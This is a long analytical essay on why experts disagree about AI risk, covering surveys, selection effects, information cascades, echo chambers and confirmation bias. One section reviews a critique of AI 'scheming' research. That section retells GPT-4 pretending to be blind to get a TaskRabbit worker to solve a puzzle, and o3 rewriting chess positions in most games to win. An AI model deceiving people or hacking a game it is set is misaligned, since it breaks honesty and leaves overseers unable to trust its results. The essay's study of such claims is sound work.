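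*How I failed to form views on AI safety* (2022) is an account by a Finnish data scientist who helped to run an effective altruism group. Her professors had taught her to worry about biased data, military uses and lost jobs, and at work AI seemed neither powerful nor dangerous. When friends in the group told her that AI might cause human extinction, she avoided the question, at first by saying that she didn't know enough to have an opinion. Then she decided that she wasn't talented enough to work on the problem. A podcast episode seemed to confirm this, because it described a doctorate from a particular research group as the minimum qualification, though another student heard the same episode and concluded that motivation was enough. Later she told herself that other threats, such as engineered pandemics, were more likely, but she eventually noticed that she believed only in dangers she knew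 nothing about.

In 2021 she finally read *Superintelligence*, which made her take the risk less seriously, and *Human Compatible* by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, which she liked much better. She also took an introductory course, where she noticed that she was playing an "AI safety compatible" version of herself. In this role she could discuss the ideas fluently and express new opinions, but her own opinions did not change.

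She was afraid of where the reading might lead. If she decided that AI risk did not matter, the movement she admired had made an enormous mistake, and she would have to leave it or hide what she thought. If she decided that it did matter, almost everyone who had taught her about AI was wrong. When she asked her friends whether they would still want her around as a sceptic, they said yes, but she still did not reach a view. Meanwhile, she knew about AI and seemed unconvinced, so an acquaintance had begun to take the risk less seriously.

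Both writers are probably unusual, since people who were sure from the start have less reason to publish an account of their doubts.

### Field's survey of experts

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) looks for the beliefs behind experts' concern about AI risk, or their lack of it. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and 111 responded. The respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the average ratings for five of the statements.

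| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

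The column for safety researchers is based on very few people. Field reports that they made up 9.3% of the sample, which would be ten people out of 111, but the percentages for the different careers fit only if 86 people answered the career question, eight of them safety researchers. Every average in the column is a multiple of one seventh, so probably only seven of them rated the statements. Most came from a single fellowship in Cambridge, so their answers may not be typical of the profession. The fellowship also funded the survey, and Field was one of its fellows.

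Field found two clusters of answers. People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to think the risks were overstated, that an off switch would work and that AGI should come soon. People who saw it as an "uncontrollable agent" expected it to develop a drive to preserve itself and wanted more caution. This split is similar to the dispute between design and emergence that Koçak and colleagues found in podcast interviews.

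But the clusters are groups of beliefs, and many people do not fit neatly into either. Field linked two beliefs if their correlation was at least 0.25, and at that level one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated. These add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents agreed with both.

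The survey also measured how well people knew certain AI safety terms. Scalable oversight means ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Instrumental convergence is the tendency of agents with different final goals to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. Coherent extrapolated volition is a proposal that AI should do what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed.

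| Term | Know it well or fairly well | Never heard of it, or only heard of it | Same, academics only |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | 47% | 33% | 30% |
| Scalable oversight | 23% | 58% | 63% |
| Instrumental convergence | 21% | 63% | 70% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 8% | 77% | 80% |

In the abstract, Field writes that only 21% of the experts "had heard of" instrumental convergence. That is a mistake, because 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Another 16% knew a little about it, so at least 37% had heard of it. The true figure is probably higher, because the other 63% includes anyone who had heard the term but knew nothing more.

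People can also know an idea without knowing its name. Of the same experts, 43% were unfamiliar with "empirical risk minimization", the textbook name for fitting a model by minimizing its average error on the training data, though many of them probably do this every week. Similarly, 51% agreed that advanced AI would develop self-preservation drives, but far fewer knew the name for the argument. The safety researchers, for their part, knew less than the others about some standard topics in machine learning.

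### Does reading cause worry, or worry cause reading?

Field found that the people who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned, and suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. Of the respondents who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Part of this gap is due to the seven safety researchers, whose average agreement score of 1.29 is too low for any of them to have agreed. If all seven were in the group that knew the term, leaving them out would raise the 15% to a little over 20%, still well below 41%. The connection therefore probably holds among other researchers too, but it is weak, since familiarity with instrumental convergence accounts for only about 5% of the variation in whether people think the risks are overstated.

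The connection could also run the other way, because people who are already worried may choose to read more. Suppose 200 of 1,000 researchers are worried before they have read anything. Half of them then read the safety literature, as do a tenth of the other 800. Of the 180 readers, 100 are worried, or 56%, compared with only 12% of the 820 who read nothing. A survey would find a strong link between knowledge and concern, even though reading had not changed anyone's view.

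There is some evidence that concern about AI risk can come before reading about it. When the Finnish data scientist asked her friends what they had read before they became convinced, they usually said they had always thought the subject important and had started reading for that reason. In the 2023 survey, researchers who had thought a lot about the question gave a median extinction risk of 9%, against 5% for those who had thought about it little. Grace and colleagues warn that, in such comparisons, people may think about the subject because they are already concerned. Concern and study could also have a common cause, since someone who joins a university group is likely to pick up its vocabulary and its worries together.

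Reading sometimes changes people's minds. The data scientist found three people who had worked in machine learning before coming to AI safety, and all three said *Superintelligence* had deeply influenced them. But the book had the opposite effect on her. If sceptics simply lacked information, her two books and a course should have made more difference.

Field's survey included an experiment that could help separate these explanations. Each participant read one of four short passages, chosen at random, and then rated the nine statements again. In one, Russell explained why a machine's goals might conflict with people's. Another came from an essay by the technologist Bill Joy about the dangers of new technologies in general, and a third from *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid account of AI in the near future. The fourth, a magazine article about preventing malicious uses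 of AI, mentioned neither AGI nor extinction and served as the baseline.

Participants found Russell's passage the most convincing. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but no effect was statistically significant, and Field takes this as support for the view that experts hold firm, distinct worldviews. The experiment was too small to show that, because only 87 people reached this stage, or about 22 for each passage. If the changes in people's ratings had a standard deviation of one point, the average changes for two passages would have to differ by about 2 × √(2/22), or 0.6 of a point on the five-point scale, to be statistically significant. Five minutes of reading would seldom move an expert that far, though a month of reading might.

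### Five weeks of training

Longer courses give people more time to change their minds, but their organisers seldom measure beliefs about risk. ARENA is a London course that trains people for technical work on AI safety. According to the *ARENA 8.0 Impact Report*, its 26 participants in May and June 2026 rated their confidence that AI safety was the right field for them at 7.4 out of 10 before the course and 8.7 at the end. The *ARENA 7.0 Impact Report* gives a rise of only 0.4 for the 29 participants in the previous course. Someone can grow more confident about a career without thinking disaster any more likely, and the organisers did not publish participants' estimates of the risk before and after the course.

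The participants were also far from a random group. The organisers advertised mainly to people who already knew something about AI safety, and selected from 571 applications partly by how likely applicants were to work on safety rather than on AI in general. Participants then spent five weeks in an office full of safety researchers. One participant valued "orienting myself to what people seem to think is important", which could mean learning from experts or simply adopting their opinions. The organisers could learn more by also surveying applicants who narrowly missed a place, and asking both groups for their credences before the course and again some months later.

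### Who enters and who stays away

If only worried people enter a field, we can learn little about the evidence from the average level of worry in that field. Suppose 1,000 graduates have all seen the same evidence but disagree about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. The more worried graduates are more likely to go into AI safety and less likely to take a job building AI.

| Credence in catastrophe | Graduates | Enter AI safety | Build AI |
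|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 500 | 0 | 100 |
| 10% | 300 | 3 | 30 |
| 30% | 150 | 15 | 6 |
| 60% | 50 | 15 | 0 |
| **Average credence** | **11.5%** | **41.8%** | **5.0%** |

The safety researchers' average is more than eight times that of the people building AI, though both groups know the same things. A newcomer who met only one group would get a badly distorted idea of what graduates think.

Suppose the evidence had been more reassuring, so that 800 graduates gave 2%, 100 gave 10%, 80 gave 30% and 20 gave 60%. The average among all graduates falls by almost half, to 6.2%. If they choose careers in the same way as before, 15 of them enter AI safety, less than half the previous number, but their average is 40.7%, almost the same as before. The field's size would be a better clue to the evidence than its average opinion if funding and fashion did not also affect size.

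Real surveys show a similar pattern. The median risk estimate in the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* was five times that of AI researchers at large. One reader complained that the summit's organisers had chosen guests partly because they shared particular ideas, and an organiser accepted this as fair for an event about existential risk. Another reader added that people who expect AGI to take a long time are less likely to become safety leaders, so the group's timelines are probably too short to represent wider opinion. By contrast, Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers suggests they are not concerned. A commenter on *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* compares quoting specialists on AI risk to quoting philosophers of religion on God. Most philosophers of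 religion believe in God, but it would be misleading to conclude that most philosophers do.

Selection among the people who build AI is harder to see. In Field's survey, industry respondents were slightly more likely than academics to call the risks overstated, but Grace and colleagues found a median extinction estimate of 5% in both groups. Both groups chose to work on AI, so we cannot tell from comparing them how many others stayed away because it frightened them. The invented example also overstates the separation between people who fear AI and people who build it. Some of the people the Carnegie Mellon student met regarded AI as an existential threat and thought the leading companies were the best place to work on it.

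People select themselves into surveys as well. Grace and colleagues tried to limit this by keeping their invitations vague and offering $50 for taking part, but Thomas Dietterich still declined after reading the questions. People who find the subject strange may never be invited at all. The Finnish data scientist recommended some books on effective altruism to a friend who studied algorithms. The friend read all of them, including *Superintelligence* and *Human Compatible*. He thought that Russell was "clearly not a madman", but could not see why Russell was worried when their own professor of machine learning was not. He decided that AI risk was too weird for him and that he would stay out of it.

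## How does a close community become too sure?

The Finnish student of algorithms took his professor's lack of worry as a reason not to worry himself. This was reasonable if the professor had studied the question. But if the professor had picked up the view from colleagues, who had picked it up from theirs, the student was relying on whoever had studied it first, and perhaps nobody had. People who worry about AI also take many of their beliefs from one another. Either group can become much surer than its evidence justifies without anyone being careless or dishonest.

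### Following the people in front

In an information cascade, people copy the decisions of those before them, so the agreement of many rests on the evidence of a few. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) models how a cascade starts. People decide one after another whether to adopt something, such as a new variety of corn, and adopting is equally likely to be right or wrong. Each person has a private clue, which points the right way with probability p, and can see the decisions of everyone before them but not their clues.

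Suppose p, the chance that a person's clue is right, is 70%. The first person follows her clue. The second can work out her clue from her decision. If his own clue agrees with hers, he makes the same decision. If not, the two clues cancel out and he tosses a coin.

If the first two people chose differently, the third learns nothing from them and follows her own clue. But if both adopted, she should adopt too, even if her clue is negative. The first adoption favours adopting by a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.3, or 2.33. The second is weaker evidence because it may have come from a coin toss, and its ratio is 0.85/0.65, or 1.31. The two ratios multiply to 3.05. Her own negative clue divides this by 2.33, which leaves 1.31, so she should still think adopting is 57% likely to be right.

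The fourth person knows that the third would have made the same choice whatever her clue was, so he learns nothing from her decision and is in the same position she was. So is everyone after him, up to the thousandth person. A thousand people now agree, on evidence that justifies a credence of only 75%. With clues of this quality, the crowd makes the wrong choice about 25% of the time, hardly better than the 30% for one person acting alone. If 25 people wrote down their clues before anyone spoke, the majority would be wrong less than 2% of the time.

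The people in the model reason well and aren't trying to fit in. They aren't over-confident either, because they know that the later decisions add little evidence. Someone becomes over-confident when they count the thousand adopters as a thousand pieces of evidence.

Bikhchandani and colleagues also show that an expert at the front of the queue can do harm. If the first person's clue is slightly more reliable than everyone else's, the second person copies her, and the choices that later people see reflect only her clue. They would be better off if she were slightly less reliable than they are, because the second person would then use his own clue. But cascades break easily. Even public evidence weaker than one person's private clue can be enough to make people use their own clues again.

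The model fits yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to leave a job to work on AI safety or whether to dismiss the subject. It fits stated probabilities less well, because saying 15% instead of 10% reveals more about a person's evidence than saying yes. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention a proof that crowds generally reach the right answer when people can choose from a continuous range of actions. People who argue about AI also publish their reasons, and in the model a crowd that can see everyone's clues eventually corrects itself. Cascades are therefore most likely where people hear a conclusion without the reasons for it, as the algorithms student did.

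### Counting one opinion five times

The number of people who hold a belief can also mislead someone when they all got it from the same source. Suppose a student thinks there is a 20% chance that AGI will arrive within five years, and then meets five people who believe it will. She judges that each of them would be twice as likely to believe this if it were true as if it were false. Her conversations with them may feel exactly the same whether they reached their opinions independently or are all repeating the same podcast guest. If they reached their opinions independently, she should multiply her starting odds of 1 to 4 by 2 five times, which gives 32 to 4, or 89%. If they are all repeating the guest, she should multiply by 2 only once, which gives 2 to 4, or 33%.

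In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (2018), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen borrows Wittgenstein's example of a reader who goes through a stack of identical newspapers and becomes surer of the headline with every copy. Agreement can be worthless as evidence even if nobody copied. If someone who believes in the Paleo diet chooses advisers because they also believe in it, the advisers were certain to agree about the diet.

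Copied opinions do sometimes deserve weight, though. Most of the scientists who agree that the climate is changing have not analysed the data themselves, but they have good reasons to trust the climate specialists who have, and Nguyen accepts that their agreement counts for something. In the student's case, four of the five people might have checked the podcast guest's argument before repeating it. If each of them would pass on a sound argument 90% of the time and an unsound one 60% of the time, each one's agreement multiplies her odds by 1.5. Together, the four raise her odds from 2 to 4 (33%) to about 10 to 4 (72%). To justify that increase, she has to find out what the four people did before they agreed, and few people ask about that.

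### Like-minded company

When people who lean the same way discuss a question, they tend to end up with a more extreme version of the view they started with. Psychologists call this group polarisation. One explanation is that most of the arguments they hear favour the side they already lean towards. Another is that people want the group's approval, so they move a little further than average in the direction the group admires.

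A group isn't always wrong to become more confident after its members talk. If five people start at even odds and each finds a different argument for short timelines with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, each will be at 60%. When they share their arguments, the combined ratio is 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, and all five should move to 88%. This is correct if there are no other arguments. But if another five people have each found an equally strong argument for long timelines, and missed the discussion because they had lost interest in the subject, the right answer is 50%.

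Nguyen calls a group with such a gap an epistemic bubble. Other voices are missing, often by accident, because people get their news from friends they chose for other reasons. Everyone in the bubble may be reliable. Someone whose friends were all excellent professors of aesthetics would hear about every new opera but might not notice the country sliding into fascism. The remedy is to bring in the missing people or arguments, since members have no particular reason to reject them.

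Members of an echo chamber have heard the other voices and learned to distrust them. Nguyen defines an echo chamber as a community whose members must share certain core beliefs, including reasons to think outsiders dishonest or incompetent. His example is the American radio host Rush Limbaugh, who had an explanation ready for every opposing view and for the bad motives of whoever held it. Giving his listeners an opposing newspaper article would do little good and might even strengthen their trust in him, because he had told them to expect lies from newspapers. Members have to reconsider whom they trust before new arguments can have much effect, and for some that would mean rebuilding most of what they believe.

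### Two experiments on crowds

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, tested whether people do better to keep their estimates to themselves. They put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12. The students answered six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland recorded in 2006, and gave five estimates for each. Between estimates, they saw either the group's average, everyone's individual answers, or nothing. They earned money for each estimate close to the truth, and they had no reason to please anyone because they sat in separate cubicles.

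When students saw other people's answers, their own answers converged, but the group's combined estimate did not become significantly more accurate. The truth also ended up nearer the edge of the range of answers, so an official who consulted such a group would have been more likely to rule it out. These students also grew more confident than those who hadn't seen anyone else's answers.

A formula that Lorenz and colleagues use helps to show what happened:

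squared error of the average = average squared error of individuals − variance of their estimates.

Suppose two people guess 60 and 120 when the truth is 100. Their average guess is 90, which has a squared error of 100. Their individual squared errors are 1,600 and 400, which average 1,000, and the variance of their guesses is 900. If they compare guesses and both say 90, the variance drops to zero and the average guess is no better than before. But each person is more accurate, because their individual squared errors have both fallen to 100.

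Individual errors also fell in Zurich. Becker (2018) points out in *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* that if the spread of answers falls and the group's error does not change, individual errors must have fallen. A later analysis of the Zurich data confirmed that they had. The students therefore had some reason to feel surer. Their agreement would mainly mislead an outsider who thought that twelve similar answers must be close to the truth.

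An earlier experiment by the same researcher, reported in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* (Becker, Brackbill and Centola, 2017), gave a more hopeful result. People were randomly assigned to a decentralised network, where everyone had the same number of contacts, a centralised one, where a few people had far more influence than the rest, or a control group. According to Penn Engineering, participants estimated things like the calories in a plate of food, saw their contacts' guesses and revised their own twice, for a prize of up to $10. The group's average became more accurate in the decentralised networks, but in the centralised ones it was as likely to get worse as to get better, because the outcome depended on whether the central people happened to be right.

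An average can improve in this way if the people with the worst guesses revise them most, because that gives more weight to the people who knew more.

The two experiments probably differ because the researchers combined the estimates in different ways. The shape of the network does not explain the difference, because nobody in Zurich had a privileged position either. Switzerland recorded 198 murders, but a few of the Zurich students made such enormous guesses that the ordinary average of the first guesses was 838. Lorenz and colleagues therefore judged the groups by the geometric mean, which gives extreme guesses less weight. It was already close to the truth at 174, so there was little room for improvement. They also noticed that the groups became slightly more accurate, which they attributed to the kind of average they had shown the students. Becker and colleagues studied the ordinary average,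 which a conversation can improve a great deal. If five people guess 100, 150, 200, 250 and 3,300, their average is 800, but if the last person comes down to 500, the average falls to 240.

Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants, including these two. They found that the effect of social influence depends on the spread of the first guesses as well as on the network. When the guesses had a long tail of very high values, groups were more likely to improve by interacting, and centralised influence did better than equal influence. Equal influence did better when the guesses were evenly spread. A leader picked at random is unlikely to be the person who said 3,300, so following a leader usually protects the group from the most extreme guess. This qualifies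 Centola's view, in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence* (2022), that centralisation is the property that governs whether a crowd is wise.

All of this evidence comes from questions with known answers. A person who won't change her estimate of the calories in a plate of food may well have counted calories before, and the group does well to move towards her estimate. In an argument about extinction, somebody may hold firm because of temperament, or because their job depends on it, and the others can't tell this from knowledge. The experiments suggest that discussing AI risk will make the members' views more alike and the members more confident, but they give no reason to expect the group to become more accurate.

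### Whose timelines are they?

In October 2022 Clarke, in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to*, suspected that few of the people who quoted AI timelines had formed an independent impression, meaning a view based on their own reasoning before allowing for what others think. He worried that they were treating one another's timelines as separate evidence when all of them came from "the same (e.g.) ten people". If he was right, people would think the question was nearly settled and change their minds too little when new evidence came in. Groups of friends would also arrive at similar dates for no good reason.

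A standard formula gives an idea of how much is at stake. If n people make estimates whose errors have a correlation of r with one another, their average is only as reliable as that of a smaller number of independent people:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

With 91 people and a correlation (r) of just 0.1, the effective number is 9.1. With a thousand people it is 9.9, and it can never exceed 1/r, which here is ten. A fairly weak common influence can therefore reduce a whole community to the equivalent of Clarke's ten people. Even forecasters who have never met can have correlated views, because they may all be relying on METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete. If those measurements are misleading, the forecasters will all be wrong in the same direction.

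Ninety-one users of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum filled in a survey linked from Clarke's post. They ranked the three people they deferred to most on timelines. The two most common answers were themselves and Ajeya Cotra, who had written a long report estimating when transformative AI would arrive. Both came up at least twice as often as any of the rest. Next came Daniel Kokotajlo, Holden Karnofsky, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky. The organisers grouped Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano together because they thought the three relied on similar assumptions, so the five leading names amounted to about three sources.

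Deference was quite concentrated, and perhaps more so than the answers showed, because some of the less popular names probably deferred to the popular ones. But the organisers found more variety than they had expected, and more people who said they relied on their own judgement. Some of those people may have overestimated their independence. One reader suggested that the survey showed whom people *claim* to defer to. The respondents were volunteers, and many had presumably just read a warning about deference. They answered before ChatGPT came out, so the names may be different now.

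Even people who try to judge for themselves may be deferring without noticing. A reader of Clarke's post described how this happens. An impressive person says AGI is near and gives technical reasons. The listener thinks the reasons have convinced her, but she would not have accepted them from a stranger, and she has not heard the counterarguments the speaker left out.

Another reader recalled that in 2018 more than a dozen people told him AI would very soon reach a certain level of ability. When he asked why, they said that smart people they trusted were saying so. He asked a couple of those smart people, who had heard it from other smart people and from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The dozen opinions were therefore little more evidence than one. The prediction came true about a year later, and the dozen were right to listen to Hassabis. If they made a mistake, it was to become more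 confident because the others agreed.

As a remedy, Clarke proposed that people who quote a date should say how they arrived at it. It is respectable to say that they took it from Cotra because she seems to have thought about it most. A listener who hears this from five people then knows to count it as one estimate rather than five.

### Money, cities and friends

AI safety has many of the features that make such double counting likely. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a field where a few people fund, train, employ and befriend one another. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to powerful AI. It is also Transformer's main funder, so the criticism comes from within that network. A small group of like-minded donors also pays for a sizable share of the programmes that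 train newcomers, including ARENA.

METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano founded after working at OpenAI. It has hired people from AI companies and from the organisations that fund and recruit for AI safety. Christiano later led safety work at the American government's centre for AI standards, and his wife advises Coefficient Giving on AI. None of this is improper, but a student who hears the same opinion from a funder, a testing organisation and a government office might easily mistake it for three independent opinions.

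The researchers also live close together, mostly in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, where many of them share houses, offices and romantic partners. They publish much of their work on LessWrong and on a more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. To join the forum, a person must earn the trust of existing members, and a job in AI alignment is not enough. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked researchers outside universities why they did not publish in the usual machine learning venues. One answer was that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to.

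These ties make groupthink possible, but they do not prove that it has happened. The best evidence in Transformer's account that the ties have had an effect concerns mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what goes on inside a neural network. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks the enthusiasm for it is misguided and blames the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and allied funders. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability keep rediscovering known methods because they don't read the mainstream literature. This is what one would expect of a bubble, but it is evidence about which research becomes popular, and only weak evidence of whether the same people overestimate the danger of AI.

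### The chimpanzee that signed "water bird"

Researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute have made a more direct criticism. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares studies of "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its makers did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Her trainers had raised her like a child. They and other ape researchers recorded the most impressive things their animals did without asking how often such combinations of signs would occur by chance.

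The psychologist Herbert Terrace began as an enthusiast for ape language research and hoped that his own chimpanzee, Nim, would one day interpret for wild apes. But after recording Nim's sessions and counting the signs, he found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it, and that Nim mostly repeated signs for food and play until he got what he wanted. Funding for the field collapsed after Terrace published.

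Summerfield and colleagues see a similar danger in research on scheming. They write that most of the papers come from a small, overlapping set of authors in a "tight-knit community" that has argued AGI may be near. Sincerely worried people may read too much into a machine's behaviour. A count of shared authors would make this easier to judge, but the paper's better evidence comes from the studies themselves.

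In one famous story, GPT-4 hired a worker through TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a visual puzzle for it. People who retell it seldom mention that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing. In another study, researchers reported that AI models often cheat at chess by hacking the game, but they counted unexpected moves as hacks, and those may just have been bad moves. The claim still held for OpenAI's o3, which tried to rewrite the position of the pieces in 74% of games, compared with 8% for the Chinese model DeepSeek R1.

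These mistakes all make AI look more dangerous, as one would expect if the researchers' worries were affecting their judgement. But Summerfield and colleagues chose the examples to make their point, and acknowledge that their criticisms do not apply to every paper. They also think that future systems may well scheme, and ask for better experiments because they take the danger seriously. Like Terrace, they are close to the research they criticise, so the criticism came from within the wider field.

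### Speed, and other people's circles

Members of the AI safety community have reasons for publishing informally and hiring people they know. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which in his field is like three years elsewhere. Peer review in computer science is often poor. So many overworked reviewers were feeding papers to ChatGPT that a leading conference added a statement condemning the practice. Posts on LessWrong, meanwhile, can attract detailed criticism within hours or days, which is more than most journals offer. An independent researcher who was hiring for his team said that people he already knew were much easier to vet than strangers.

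Speed is a good reason to publish before review, but not a reason to be confident in what one has published. The reasoning can also be circular, because a belief in short timelines becomes a reason to skip the outside scrutiny that might show it to be wrong. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, observes that someone who expects AGI to take off within two years may feel there is no time to write papers.

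The community's isolation was only partly by choice. Krueger says that until recently most academics regarded work on AI alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies interpretability at Harvard, compares their suspicion to how people feel about someone recruiting for a religion. Researchers whom universities did not take seriously had to find money, colleagues and readers elsewhere. This has begun to change, and applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, have risen about twentyfold in three years.

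The academics who dismissed AI risk also formed a close community. A department in which nobody has read the arguments for AI risk is a bubble, and a student who hears five lecturers there call the idea silly may be hearing one opinion repeated five times. Krueger has warned LessWrong's users that some established researchers go further and place them at the peak of "mount stupid", where people know least and are most confident. Anyone who thinks that of a whole website has no reason to read it, which is how Nguyen's echo chambers work.

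Some people in AI safety treat their critics in the same way. A reader of Clarke's post called this "anti-deference" and gave the example of Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who argues that today's methods cannot produce AGI. If nobody in the community takes Marcus seriously, people may expect AGI even sooner after he says it is far off. That would be reasonable only if Marcus were wrong more often than someone guessing at random. Someone with a poor record deserves to be ignored, but ignoring them means leaving one's credence unchanged.

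AI company staff also have colleagues who share their outlook, and their employers control what they publish. A former OpenAI employee described to Transformer an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who read papers and blog posts for anything that might look bad. Most of their comments were about appearances rather than whether the research was sound. Another former researcher there said it was much easier to get approval for claims about how good AI would be than about its drawbacks. Some staff do not start a project if they expect the company to block it, so outsiders can't ask to see the results.

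## Why do people keep a view against new evidence?

Researchers can keep a view long after the evidence weighs against it, even if they have no employer to please and no like-minded friends. Psychologists call the tendency to favour what one already believes confirmation bias. One of its causes is motivated reasoning, in which people unconsciously reason towards a comfortable or useful conclusion.

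In *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*, Herd (2026), who studied bias in the brain before moving to AI safety, suggests that people learn to think about whatever has felt rewarding. Being right is rewarding, but so is agreeing with friends, or finding that you don't have to rethink several years of work. A thought that might lead to an unwelcome conclusion feels slightly unpleasant, so people turn to another before examining it. Herd noticed that he had put off his own article because he was afraid of writing it badly. He thinks either side of the AI debate can be the comfortable one, since some people want to look forward to a bright future and others take pride in facing a terrible one.

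### Choosing, judging and remembering

A person can favour a belief when choosing what to read, when judging what they read, and when recalling it later. Psychologists use inconsistent terms for this. *A New Method for Re-Analyzing Evaluation Bias* lists eight that overlap, including "myside bias" and "congeniality bias", and distinguishes biased choice of information from biased judgement of it.

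The main evidence for biased choice is a 2009 meta-analysis by Hart, Albarracín and colleagues. They pooled experiments, mostly on university students, in which people chose between information that supported their view and information that opposed it. People were almost twice as likely to choose the supporting information. Albarracín told the Illinois News Bureau that the good news was that people do look at the other side about a third of the time.

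People's preference for information that supports their view had an average effect size, d, of 0.36, where d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. The preference was stronger for subjects connected to people's values (0.51) than for other subjects (0.24). It was also stronger among people who felt unsure of their view (0.45) than among confident ones (0.23), so avoiding the other side may be a sign of doubt. When the opposing information was more useful, for example to someone preparing for a debate, people preferred it (d = −0.39).

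In *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, Taber and Lodge (2006) studied how people choose and judge arguments. Their two experiments, on gun control and affirmative action, involved a total of 262 political science students. In one task, each student could open eight of 16 hidden arguments, labelled only with the organisations that had made them. The students were told to be even-handed because they would have to explain the issue to others. The third of students who knew most about politics still took 70–75% of their arguments from their own side. Knowledgeable opponents of gun control typically opened six arguments from the National Rifle Association or the Republican Party and two from the other side.

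In another task, students rated the strength of four arguments on each side. Those with strong views or a lot of knowledge rated arguments they agreed with as stronger, although Taber and Lodge had told everyone to set their feelings aside. They also spent 25–50% longer on the arguments they disagreed with. When Taber and Lodge asked students to write down their thoughts, they found that the students had used that time to look for faults and had hardly commented on the arguments they agreed with.

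The usual effect is smaller. From studies of political bias, Herd estimates that people rate a welcome argument about 8–16% higher than an unwelcome one, roughly the difference between 4 and 3.5 on a seven-point scale.

Biased recall has the weakest support. In the experiments Herd reviewed, people remembered arguments for their own side about 10% better at most, and in some they remembered the opposing arguments better. These experiments prompted people to recall a particular set of arguments, but the arguments that come to mind unprompted may matter more. Herd suspects that what comes to mind is often the other side's most irritating argument, which is rarely its best.

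### Findings that have not held up

Some alarming claims about stubbornness have turned out to be wrong, or at least much too broad. The best known is the backfire effect, in which correcting a false belief makes people hold it more firmly. Poynter (2016) describes the original finding by Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler that conservatives who read that Iraq had not had weapons of mass destruction became more likely to believe that it had. Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood tried corrections on 36 topics with 8,100 people and found a backfire effect only for the Iraqi weapons. After extending the work to 52 topics and more than 10,100 people, Wood and Porter (2017) report in *The Elusive Backfire Effect* that no correction backfired. Most people moved towards the facts, even on subjects that divide the parties.

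An earlier experiment suggested that listing myths about vaccines next to the facts could spread the myths. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* did not reproduce this result in a study that measured each belief with several questions instead of one. Answers to a single question are often unreliable, so the original researchers may have mistaken noise for a real effect.

Taber and Lodge found that some students became more extreme after reading arguments from both sides. Of the students who rated arguments about affirmative action, the most knowledgeable third ended up with views about 27% more extreme. This is different from backfire, because half of what the students read supported their views. Taber and Lodge acknowledge that several earlier teams had looked for this result and not found it.

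Their other striking result, that knowledgeable people are more biased, needs the same caution, because each group they compared had only about 20 students. Later researchers reported something similar for people who are good with numbers, who seemed to use that skill to defend their politics. Herd, one reviewer summarising a large literature, writes that these effects have not replicated, but also that knowledge and intelligence don't usually reduce bias. If he is right, a professor of machine learning and a first-year student are about equally likely to read an unwelcome paper unfairly.

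People with extreme views are not much more rigid than others. In Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025), *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right*, psychologists who disagreed about which political groups are stubborn designed a test together. They considered 44 measures of rigidity and could all accept only one, which was how little a person's belief changes after seeing evidence. Among 6,181 Americans, conservatives were more rigid than liberals by a d of about 0.05, which means a randomly chosen conservative would be more rigid than a randomly chosen liberal about 51% of the time. The effect of extremism was nearly as weak. Nobody has run this test on AI risk, but the result gives little support for assuming that someone who puts the risk at 1% or 95% must have a closed mind.

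### Herd's compounding argument

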